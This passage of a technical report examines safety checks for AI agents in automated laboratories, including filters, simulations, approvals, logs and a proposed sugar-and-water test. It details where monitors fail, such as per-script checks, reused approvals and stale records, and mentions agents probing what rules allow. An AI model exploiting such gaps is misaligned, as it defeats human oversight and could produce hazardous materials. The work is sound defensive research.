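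When the rules limit which states are allowed, a computer can work out which operations to forbid. It starts with all the allowed states and removes any from which an uncontrollable event leads outside the set. Each removal may expose other states to the same problem, so the computer repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The supervisor then forbids every operation that leads to a removed state.

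Suppose the sugar laboratory's evaporator has a timer that sometimes sticks, so that a second cycle follows the first if at least 40 mL is left. The supervisor can refuse Concentrate but can't prevent the second cycle. A full vessel at 100 g/L passes the 150 g/L rule, yet two cycles would leave 25 mL at 400 g/L. The least restrictive safe rule now allows Concentrate at up to 75 g/L for a vessel with 80 mL or more, and at up to 150 g/L for a vessel with less than 80 mL, because too little would be left for a second cycle. A limit of 75 g/L for every vessel would also be safe, but it would needlessly rule out concentrating 50 mL at 100 g/L.

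Ramadge and Wonham's example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's doors. The two animals must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. Under the least restrictive supervisor, if the cat leaves its first room, the mouse has to stay where it is. If the mouse leaves first, the cat has to stay, and the mouse may visit only rooms from which it can return.

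The requirement that both animals can get back matters because safety rules can leave a system stuck. By Schneider's analysis, adding a second rule never makes a system less safe, because each step must then satisfy both. But Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors that each avoid dead ends on their own may create one when combined. Suppose the sugar laboratory keeps its 150 g/L rule and adds a rule against discarding anything stronger than 100 g/L. Either rule alone always leaves the agent something to do. With both, the agent can end up with 100 mL at 200 g/L in vessel A and 25 mL at 200 g/L in vessel B. It can't concentrate, combine or discard these solutions, and it has no empty vessel for fresh stock.

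Finding the least restrictive supervisor takes a moderate amount of computing relative to the number of states, but there can be very many states, as there can be in an exhaustive search.

Wonham and colleagues point out that there may be no single best supervisor if the supervisor cannot observe some events. Suppose a technician can stir extra sugar into a vessel without recording it whenever the room is unlocked. The supervisor could lock the room and permit Concentrate, or leave it unlocked and refuse Concentrate. Each policy is safe and permits something the other forbids. Leaving the room unlocked while permitting Concentrate would be unsafe, so someone has to choose between the two policies.

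Enforcing time limits requires a supervisor that can start operations as well as block them. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can force one event to pre-empt another. Such a supervisor could empty a vessel before its one-day limit expired, provided the laboratory had kept a working robot and a waste bottle available.

### Rules about chemical classes

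BioScript (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018), a programming language for chips that move and mix tiny droplets, applies composition rules to real chemicals. It builds on a classification by two American agencies, which sorted 9,800 chemicals into 68 reactivity groups, such as acids and bases. In programming, a type labels what kind of thing a value is, and a type system rejects programs that combine the wrong kinds, such as by adding a number to a name. BioScript uses the reactivity groups as types, and a material can have several types because a chemical can belong to several groups.

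The rules come from a table with a cell for each pair of groups. To fill in a cell, software pairs every chemical in one group with every chemical in the other. If any pair is incompatible, the table forbids combining the two groups. Otherwise, the cell lists the groups of all the products and the two original groups, since some of each ingredient usually remains unreacted. The table deliberately lists too much so that it includes every product the underlying data predict.

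Before a program runs, BioScript infers which groups each material could belong to and rejects the program if any mixing step might be forbidden. The check also covers instructions that depend on a measurement. One example program weighs a droplet after each round of heating and tops it up if too much has evaporated. BioScript checks the top-up step even though it may never run. A material becomes unavailable once a step has used it, so a program can't pour out the same droplet twice.

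Ott and colleagues proved that a program that passes never reaches a forbidden mixing step. The proof resembles the one for the sugar laboratory. They show that such a program can always take its next step, and that the rest of the program would also pass afterwards.

In tests, BioScript rejected descriptions of five real incidents in which people had mixed incompatible chemicals, and it accepted 14 procedures known to be safe. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the programs were short.

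BioScript would not reject the seven-step sugar sequence, because sugar and water are compatible at any strength and its types don't include concentration, temperature or volume. Ott and colleagues call adding such properties a natural next step. BioScript also lets the programmer override a rejection, since scientists sometimes need a hazardous reaction. In a catalog for an AI agent, only a person should be able to do that.

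Other systems check rules against the laboratory's current state just before each operation, and some check both chemical compatibility and amounts. *LabGuard* (2026) keeps a live record of each container's contents, their amount and their temperature, and uses it to check for incompatible mixtures, overflow and overheating.

Google's VERID maintains a detailed software model of the laboratory and runs each block of commands on a copy of that model first. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. VERID rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, and the agent used seven tips instead. The command was valid and would have worked with a longer trough.

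### Slowing down near a limit

A rule that only permits or refuses is crude for equipment that an agent can adjust continuously, such as a heater or a pump. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, proposes control barrier functions, which correct a command instead of refusing it. The designer chooses a function *h* that measures the margin of safety. It is positive inside the limits, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Every command *u* must then satisfy

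∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

Here *x* is the state of the laboratory, *f* describes how the state changes by itself, and *g* describes the effect of the command. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. On the right, α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin. A common choice is a constant γ times *h*. The fastest rate at which the margin may shrink therefore falls as the margin gets smaller and is zero at the boundary, so a system that starts within the limits stays within them.

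Suppose the sugar laboratory has an evaporator with an adjustable rate, and that nothing evaporates when it is off, so *f* is zero. If *c* is the concentration, the margin is 300 − *c*. Removing *u* mL per hour from *V* mL raises the concentration by *cu*/*V* g/L per hour, so with γ equal to 1 per hour, the condition is

*cu*/*V* ≤ 300 − *c*.

With 10 grams of sugar in 50 mL, the concentration is 200 g/L and the evaporator may remove up to 25 mL per hour. The maximum falls to 8 mL per hour at 250 g/L and to about 1.2 mL per hour at 290 g/L. If the agent requests 20 mL per hour at 200 g/L, the software leaves the command unchanged. It reduces a request for 50 mL per hour to 25, because *Safe-SDL* uses the safe command closest to the one requested.

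Barrier functions work only if the laboratory always has a command strong enough to keep the process safe. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted that the reaction would heat up faster than the equipment could cool it. Slowing the pump would not have helped once the catalyst was in the vessel, so the software had to block the command beforehand. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the new plan passed. Discrete steps therefore need a check before they start, even in a laboratory with barrier functions.

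The mathematics is well established, but there is little evidence from laboratories. *Safe-SDL* mostly draws on existing systems and benchmarks. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the design with software that monitors temperature, contact force and the distance between a robot and nearby glassware. They say they have not yet tested its safety on real hardware.

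### When the record is wrong or incomplete

The 150 g/L rule requires the software to know the concentration. The software usually calculates this from the recorded operations, and the result can be badly wrong even if nothing breaks. Delley and colleagues had an agent perform eleven serial dilutions of dyes, each meant to halve the concentration. For three of the four dyes, the measured concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step. The pipette tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, so they carried over about 70 percent of the dye instead of 50. If that error persisted through all eleven steps, the last well would contain at least 20 times as much dye as the record showed.

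An error like this defeats the rule in a single step. Suppose the agent dilutes a 300 g/L sugar solution, and the software records the result as 150 g/L. If the real dilution factor was 1.5, the solution is at 200 g/L, and the rule still allows Concentrate, which takes it to 400 g/L.

The obvious protection is to measure the concentration before every Concentrate and leave room for error. If the instrument can read up to 5 percent too low, the rule should require a reading of 142 g/L or less. If the evaporator may also remove up to 52 percent of the water, as in an earlier example, the limit falls to about 136 g/L. Better equipment can allow a somewhat higher limit. In Delley and colleagues' experiment, raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing more thoroughly brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

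Measuring the right quantity isn't enough if the sample contains something the model omits. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made the intended product and an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The instrument identified molecules by mass, so it couldn't distinguish the two. The system treated the synthesis as successful, continued to the next reactions and produced a complicated mixture. The researchers responded by adding a second instrument that works on a different principle.

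Sugar can behave similarly. In warm, slightly acidic water, table sugar slowly splits into glucose and fructose, which have the same mass. The sugar laboratory's model doesn't include this reaction. As the concentration of table sugar falls, the state rule becomes easier to satisfy, while glucose and fructose, which nobody considered, build up in the vessel.

The induction proof is still valid in such a case. For the second test, the reviewer checked whether every operation preserves the condition, but only for the operations as the catalog describes them. An unknown reaction acts as an extra operation that nobody described. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about new reactions until experiments have shown how they behave. Zhang and colleagues go further, saying that the laboratory should stop safely when it meets an unknown reaction or a hazard outside its model. To do so, it must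 detect that something is wrong, and a by-product of the same mass might go undetected.

### Permitting only what is already listed

The strictest way to handle unknown reactions is to permit a combination only if all its products are already on an approved list. If everything on the shelf is listed at the start, then everything in the laboratory stays on the list, because every permitted operation preserves this invariant. The excluded outcomes are not on the list, so no sequence of permitted operations can reach them. The allowed states suggested earlier for the sugar laboratory could serve as such a list. Their temperature limit matters because strong heating breaks sugar down into other substances.

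The list has to be closed, meaning that it must also include anything the listed materials can form together. With 20 materials there are 190 pairs, and a twenty-first material adds 20 more. The author doesn't have to investigate them all, since the software can refuse any pair that nobody has examined. Many pairs need more than one entry, though, because the products can depend on the temperature and the amounts.

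Real reactions commonly produce trace impurities, so a list with no tolerance for them would rule out most chemistry. If the author permits impurities of up to 1 percent, later operations must not concentrate them. Suppose the sugar contains a little salt. When the agent crystallizes the sugar and removes it, most of the salt stays in the remaining liquid, where its share can rise well above 1 percent. The tolerance therefore needs its own invariant.

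How much science a closed list prevents depends on the laboratory's purpose. Such a list would have interfered little with GPT-5's experiments on a single known protein, once it covered the reagents. But when a laboratory is looking for new materials, the product it hopes to find can't be on the list, so a strict closed list would prevent discoveries as well as accidents.

Listing classes of chemicals is less restrictive than listing individual products. Under BioScript's rules, a program may make an unlisted chemical if software can assign it to known groups. But the groups are coarse, and one incompatible pair of chemicals is enough to forbid every combination of their two groups. A substance's group also indicates only how it reacts, not whether the laboratory should be making it.

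A laboratory can instead extend its list in stages. A person approves one new combination in a small amount, with cautious limits on heat and pressure, and the laboratory identifies the products with at least two kinds of instrument. If the products are acceptable, the author adds them to the list and checks which existing operations may act on them. The agent can then use the new materials as freely as the old ones, but a person must approve each discovery before the agent can build on it.

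## Checking and testing the limits in a working laboratory

Even if a proof establishes that the 150 g/L rule for Concentrate covers every sequence of operations, a laboratory's software may fail to apply the rule to every request or may work from inaccurate records. Several groups have built programs that check an AI agent's requests before they reach the instruments, and some have measured how well the checks work. A request can pass through up to five stages: a check of its format and inputs, a simulation, a comparison with the current state of the laboratory, approval by a person, and a record afterwards.

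### Format and instrument limits

The first stage confirms that a command exists and that its inputs are within range, as PUDA's validator does. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes biology protocols and then the code to run them. The order of its work is controlled by a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Software compares every operation the agent designs with a register of limits for 22 instruments. If it finds a violation, the agent has to correct its work, and code that fails can't run.

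In simulation, BioProAgent scored 95.6 percent for compliance with these limits. ReAct, a common agent design, scored 21.0 percent with the same tools. ReAct could have called the rule checker but often didn't, so making the check compulsory seems to matter as much as having a checker.

Compliance alone is a poor measure of success, though. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.6 percent for compliance without agent software, mainly by writing simple, cautious code, but it set only 29 percent of the parameters correctly. BioProAgent, which ran on the same model, set 61 percent correctly.

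A protocol *P* passes the instrument check if

∏ Check(*op*, *c*) = 1,

where the product runs over every operation *op* in *P* and every limit *c* on the instrument it uses. Check is 1 if the operation respects the limit and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation makes the whole product zero. For the seven-step sugar sequence every factor would be 1, so the sequence would pass.

BioProAgent catches some ordering mistakes, such as sealing a plate before adding liquid to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested it on nine long protocols totalling 547 steps, the longest with 238. It completed all nine and scored 95 percent for compliance, but the group did not assess what the protocols would have produced.

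*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory that stored a message in DNA. One of its agents writes the instrument code and checks it against descriptions drawn from the instruments' manuals. In one case the agent detected that its code omitted a reagent transfer, so later machines would have heated and measured empty wells. The version of AutoDNA published in Nature also uses the simulation described earlier.

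The DNA storage experiment took 162.9 hours and 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments, and people intervened only to refill reagents. It is by far the longest sequence in any of these studies, and it shows that an AI-run laboratory can complete a long sequence as planned. But Wu and colleagues wanted the final product, so the experiment couldn't show whether the checks would stop a sequence that led to an unwanted one.

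### Simulation before a run

The most thorough test of a simulation check comes from quantum physics. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent write code for experiments that trap charged atoms and control them with lasers at Duke University and the University of Maryland. A program called the safety filter blocks any request from the agent to the equipment that lacks a token, which is a permission tied to the exact contents of that request.

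When the agent submits a script, the filter screens the code for forbidden constructs and then runs it on a simulated copy of the equipment. The simulation lists every hardware operation the script would perform, and the filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits the operator has set. If all are within the limits, the filter issues a single-use token. If the script uses a device without configured limits, the filter blocks it and refers it to a person.

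The group tested the filter at Maryland with 1,932 generated scripts, many of them written to defeat it. The filter rejected every straightforward command that exceeded a configured limit, even when the excess built up gradually over a loop. It also approved all 631 scripts for ordinary calibration work. The filter doesn't use a language model to make decisions, so the same script under the same limits always gets the same result.

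The National Quantum Laboratory's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* divides the less reassuring approvals into cases the designers deliberately left to the operator and gaps that are still open. The code screen can't recognize every forbidden operation, the simulation doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, and one way of running files bypasses the review.

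A simulation also has to assume results for measurements that haven't happened yet. In the Duke and Maryland simulation, the detector that counts particles of light always reads zero. A script that acts on its own readings could take a path the simulation never tried, so the filter rejects any script it detects doing this. Simulating every path quickly becomes impractical, since ten measurements with two possible results each give up to 1,024 paths.

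For sequences, the filter's important limitation is that it evaluates each script only by that script's own commands. Wang, Qi and colleagues treat any device condition left by an earlier script as covered by the earlier review. The same reasoning misled the reviewers of the sugar catalog. If an agent submitted the seven sugar operations as seven scripts, a filter that simulated each one on fresh stock would never calculate a concentration above 100 g/L.

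The filter also stores scripts that have passed, so that an identical script can skip the simulation. Skipping it is reasonable for calibrations that command the same outputs on every run, but would be a serious mistake with materials that accumulate. Steps 3, 6 and 7 of the sugar sequence are the same command, Concentrate A, but only step 7 exceeds the limit.

### Comparing a request with the live laboratory

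Google's VERID avoids this mistake because it tests commands on a model that carries over from one block of commands to the next. Delley and colleagues explain that it checks the commands again when the agent sends them to the hardware. In a sugar laboratory that worked this way, the simulation of step 7 would start from 50 mL at 200 g/L and show a result of 400 g/L. The software would still need a rule against that result, but it would have the information to apply one.

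Most laboratory rules exist only as sentences in manuals. *LabGuard* describes how to turn them into checks on the laboratory's current state. A language model converts each sentence into a structured rule that lists the type of hazard, the substances, the actions covered, the condition to test and the response. For example, "never overfill a beaker" becomes a rule for pouring that adds the planned volume to the volume already in the beaker and blocks the action if the total exceeds the beaker's capacity. The model was trained on 812 examples, made by rewording 203 rules.

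The researchers then replayed 100 prepared scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe. Rules converted by hand caught 54 of the 70 unsafe scenarios, with four false alarms. Rules converted by the trained model caught 41, with seven false alarms, so the model's translation errors led to 13 more misses. The other 16 unsafe scenarios got past even the hand-converted rules, because catching them required kinds of checks that the software didn't have, such as tracking the heat from a reaction.

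In a separate test with a simulated robot, the LabGuard checks intervened in fewer than 0.5 percent of steps and did not reduce the robot's success at its tasks. But the violation count came from the checks' own log, which can't include a hazard that no check covers.

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a real robot arm to pour liquids and adjust the acidity of solutions. Each action had to pass three layers of checks. The first confirmed that the command was well formed. The second confirmed that it fit the progress of the experiment; for example, the arm could not pick up the pH meter while it was holding a test tube. The third confirmed that the action was physically possible in the current state, which the software updated using readings from a balance and a water-quality meter.

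The researchers asked three language models to bring a solution to pH 5. The checks blocked an average of six actions per run when the agent had no memory of earlier trials, and 0.67 when it had notes from those trials, including the reasons for earlier refusals.

This is encouraging for efficiency, but its meaning for safety is unclear because the agent may have made fewer mistakes or may have learned which mistakes the checks don't detect. Wang, Gao and colleagues counted the actions that the checks blocked but not the errors that the checks missed, so their figures don't show which happened. The acidity tasks also gave the agent no reason to make anything that the laboratory had excluded.

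### Human approval

A laboratory can ask a person to approve a whole campaign, as in the Toronto study, or a single action. At Duke, an action needs an operator's approval only if it is sensitive, which mainly means it could damage the equipment beyond repair, or if it is a command to an instrument that the simulation doesn't cover. In the second case, the operator's judgment replaces the automatic check.

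Approving each step is impractical for long experiments. A person who spent ten seconds on each of AutoDNA's 9,365 steps would need 26 hours. One shortcut is to approve a command for repeated use. In the Duke and Maryland system, an operator's permission can cover several uses and remains valid between sessions unless somebody revokes it.

Approving a command for repeated use is risky when its effect depends on the current state. Suppose a technician sees the agent concentrate fresh stock in vessel A and grants three uses of Concentrate A. The technician has approved step 7 without seeing the solution it will act on. A safer permission would specify the starting state as well as the command, and would lapse if that state changed.

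The request should also show its predicted result. A technician has almost nothing to judge in "Concentrate A", but anyone who knows the limit would see the problem in "Concentrate A, from 50 mL at 200 g/L to 25 mL at 400 g/L". For a longer plan, the software could show the most concentrated solution the plan would produce and the step that produces it.

Several of these systems rely on people to catch what the software can't. None of the studies measured how carefully people read the requests they approved, which makes approval the least tested of the five stages.

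### The record afterwards

The Duke and Maryland filter writes every request and decision to a log that allows additions but no changes. VERID records more, saving the state of the laboratory before, during and after each block of commands, together with video and a line-by-line record of what the hardware did.

A record like this can expose errors in the descriptions that all the earlier checks depend on. In one of Delley and colleagues' experiments, seven pipette tips mixed a dye while an eighth stayed dry. The eighth then appeared to deliver far too little dye. The agent repeated the experiment with a different tip kept dry, and the shortfall moved to that tip. The dry tip had delivered the correct amount each time. The wet tips delivered about 17 microliters instead of 12 because they carried a film of dye on their inner walls.

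The simulation had not predicted this because its model didn't include the film. A sugar laboratory with the same fault would have more sugar in its vessels than its database recorded, so it would apply the 150 g/L rule to the wrong number. When the record shows such an error, the catalog's author should correct the operation's description and repeat the search or proof that relied on it.

Delley and colleagues have not yet added lineage tracking. They expect it would help the software recognize when a series of steps amounts to making DNA or RNA, so that the product can go to a separate screening service.

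### Judging a whole workflow

The checks described so far mostly protect equipment and samples, which is operational safety. Other researchers have tried to judge whether an AI agent should be doing the research at all.

In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an AI research system whose four monitors examine the user's request, the discussion among the system's agents, the use of tools and the finished paper. They also created SciSafetyBench, a set of 240 risky research tasks in six fields. It includes 30 simulated laboratory tools and 120 cases that test whether an agent uses them safely. They report that their system scored about 35 percent higher for safety than earlier AI research systems.

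Each tool in SciSafetyBench is a function with inputs, such as the temperature of a reactor, and a list of hazardous input values or combinations. The benchmark is a good test of whether an agent can operate one instrument safely, but it was not designed to test the combined effect of several safe uses.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing that question. Its system extends SafeScientist with a verifier and a running risk level that passes from each stage of the research to the next. The verifier is a language model that reads each proposed tool call together with all the earlier ones. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is unsafe by itself, and whether the calls so far form a dangerous series. It can then allow, change or block the call.

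The researchers found 80 runs that were unsafe as a whole even though SafeScientist had approved every tool call. The new verifier caught 63 of them, or 79 percent. It did worst in information science, where it caught nine of 14.

Nearly all the improvement in tool safety came from the verifier, which reads the history. In tests on one model, the verifier alone raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1 to 89.7 percent, while the running risk level alone raised it to 79.2 percent. This makes sense because the running level is normally the highest risk found so far, so a series of steps that each look safe would leave it at "safe" unless something judged the steps together.

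The 79 percent result has several limitations. The tools were simulated, so no material passed from step to step. Another language model, GPT-4o, decided which runs were unsafe. In an informal check, its scores matched human ratings fairly well in biology and chemistry (a correlation of about 0.81) but less well in physics and materials science (about 0.62). The tasks were all meant to be risky, so the result doesn't show how often the verifier would stop ordinary work.

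A verifier of this kind can still be useful alongside fixed rules, because it might detect a worrying pattern that nobody had expressed as a limit on grams or temperatures. But it missed 17 of the 80 runs, so a laboratory that can state an excluded outcome in measurable quantities should enforce that limit with ordinary software.

A prototype that Gault released in April 2026 represents a cloud-laboratory workflow as a graph and applies ten checks to it. A graph suits the problem because it can show which product goes into which later step. The prototype comes with eight sample protocols but no measured error rate, so its reliability is unknown.

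### What the tests covered

| System | Setting | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| BioProAgent | Simulation | Protocols of up to 238 steps, for compliance with instrument limits |
| AutoDNA | Real instruments | 9,365 steps toward a product the users wanted |
| Duke and Maryland filter | Real control hardware | 1,932 scripts, each judged separately |
| LabGuard | Simulation | Single actions, checked against the current state |
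| LabEvolver | Real robot arm | Single actions during short solution preparations |
| SafeScientist | Simulated tools | Research requests and single uses of tools |
| SciTrace | Simulated tools | Series of tool calls, including 80 in which only the whole run was unsafe |

None of these systems has been tested on a long sequence of permitted physical operations that ends in an unapproved product. SciTrace tested sequences without materials, while AutoDNA ran a long sequence of real operations but had no excluded outcome. A test combining physical operations with an excluded outcome would fill this gap, and it would need only sugar and water.

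### A test with sugar and water

The test starts from an excluded outcome that the agent is known to be able to reach. The original two-vessel catalog has such an outcome, since the search found a seven-step route to 400 g/L. The agent also needs a reason to pursue it, so the evaluator could ask for the sample with the highest reading on a refractometer, which measures how strongly a liquid bends light. The reading increases with sugar concentration, so the agent has a reason to make strong solutions without the evaluator mentioning the limit.

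The first runs should have no protection beyond the ordinary checks on inputs. If the agent never exceeds 300 g/L in these runs, staying within that limit under a stricter rule would not show that the rule works.

The evaluator then adds one limit at a time and makes two kinds of run. In a replay, a simple program submits the known sequence, which tests whether the software refuses the right step. In a free run, the agent picks its own steps toward the goal. Free runs are less predictable, but they may uncover a route that the search missed because the description of the laboratory was incomplete.

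Each limit should also face ordinary work. Four suitable tasks are to make 50 mL at 100 g/L, 25 mL at 200 g/L, 100 mL at 150 g/L and 37.5 mL at 267 g/L. The last takes seven steps, just like the route to 400 g/L, but stays within the limit. In a laboratory this small, the evaluator can work out beforehand what should happen:

| Limit | Can the agent reach 400 g/L? | Ordinary tasks still possible |
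|---|---|---|
| Input checks only | Yes, in seven steps | 4 of 4 |
| No Concentrate directly after Combine | Yes, in eight steps | 4 of 4 |
| At most six operations in a sample's lineage | No | 2 of 4 |
| Only one sample at a time | No | 2 of 4 |
| At most two Concentrates, counted by label | No | 3 of 4 |
| Concentrate only at 150 g/L or less | No | 4 of 4 |

Any difference between these predictions and the results points to a fault in the laboratory or its software. If the agent exceeds 300 g/L under the last rule, for example, either the recorded concentration was wrong or a request got past the check.

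Nobody can calculate such predictions for a human approver or a language model that reviews workflows, so the test would provide the main evidence about these reviewers. The evaluator could mix the seven steps with harmless requests, submit them one at a time, and measure the share of reviewers that stop the last step and the share of harmless requests they refuse. A second group of reviewers could receive all seven steps as one plan, to see whether that makes the problem easier to spot.

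A longer version of the test, with the limit raised to 500 g/L, could also help show whether reviewers miss more as sequences get longer. After step 6, vessel A holds 50 mL at 200 g/L. The agent prepares and concentrates a third portion in vessel B, pours it into A and runs Concentrate twice more on A, leaving 25 mL at 600 g/L after eleven steps in total.

The measurements must come from outside the software under test, or the evaluator would repeat the weakness in LabGuard's robot trial. A second refractometer, which needs only a drop of liquid, can provide them if its readings go only to the evaluator. It should take a reading after every Concentrate step, because a later step could dilute a solution that had been over the limit.

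Test runs need to last long enough for a weak limit to fail. The evaluator should include several sessions, since a cap of six operations per session can't fail until the second. The evaluator should also repeat the test with deliberate faults: a lost database update, an unrecorded delivery of sugar, or a bottle that leaves the laboratory and comes back under a new name.

If a limit holds in all of *n* independent runs, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred free runs without a failure therefore support a failure rate below about 3 percent for that agent and that goal. They don't show that a different agent would fail as rarely.

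Time will limit the physical runs more than cost will. The seven-step sequence evaporates 175 mL of water, which takes three and a half hours at 50 mL per hour, so a hundred runs would occupy one evaporator for about two weeks. A sensible compromise is to simulate most of the free runs and use the real equipment for the replays, the deliberate faults and a sample of the free runs. Simulated runs can't reveal a wet pipette tip or anything else the model leaves out.

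### Signs of trouble in operation

Conditions in a laboratory can change after it passes the test. Outdated records are the most direct danger, because nearly every check relies on them. The software can compare the recorded volume in a vessel with the vessel's weight, and stop if the two disagree by more than the balance's normal error. It should always do this after an interruption. VERID has resumed experiments from its saved record after communication failures. This avoids wasting material, but it is safe only if the record includes everything that happened before the failure.

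Approvals can also become outdated. When operators of the Duke and Maryland filter tighten a limit, they have to cancel the stored approvals by hand, because the filter doesn't detect the change. Until they do, a script that passed under the old limit can still run. A new driver version or a larger rotor creates the same problem. Attaching a version number to each approval would let the software reject any that predate the current limits and equipment.

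Approvals that arrive too quickly suggest that nobody is reading the requests. A technician who approves a 40-step plan in three seconds has not reviewed it, even though the laboratory's records show an approval. A very high approval rate is harder to interpret, because most requests may be harmless. A supervisor can check whether technicians are reading the requests by occasionally inserting some that break a known rule, with the hardware disconnected, and counting how many the technicians catch.

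Staff should also review refused requests. A single refused request is usually a mistake, but a series that differ only slightly may mean that the agent is trying to find out exactly what a rule allows, whether or not it has a harmful aim. If refusals suddenly stop, the agent may have improved, but somebody should confirm that the check is still running.

Finally, the instruments' logs should match the list of approved requests. In the Toronto study, comparing the two would have revealed the injections made outside the approved campaign. In the sugar laboratory, signs of a mismatch would be an evaporator that has run longer than the approved operations required, or a sugar container that is emptying faster than it should for the number of Prepares.
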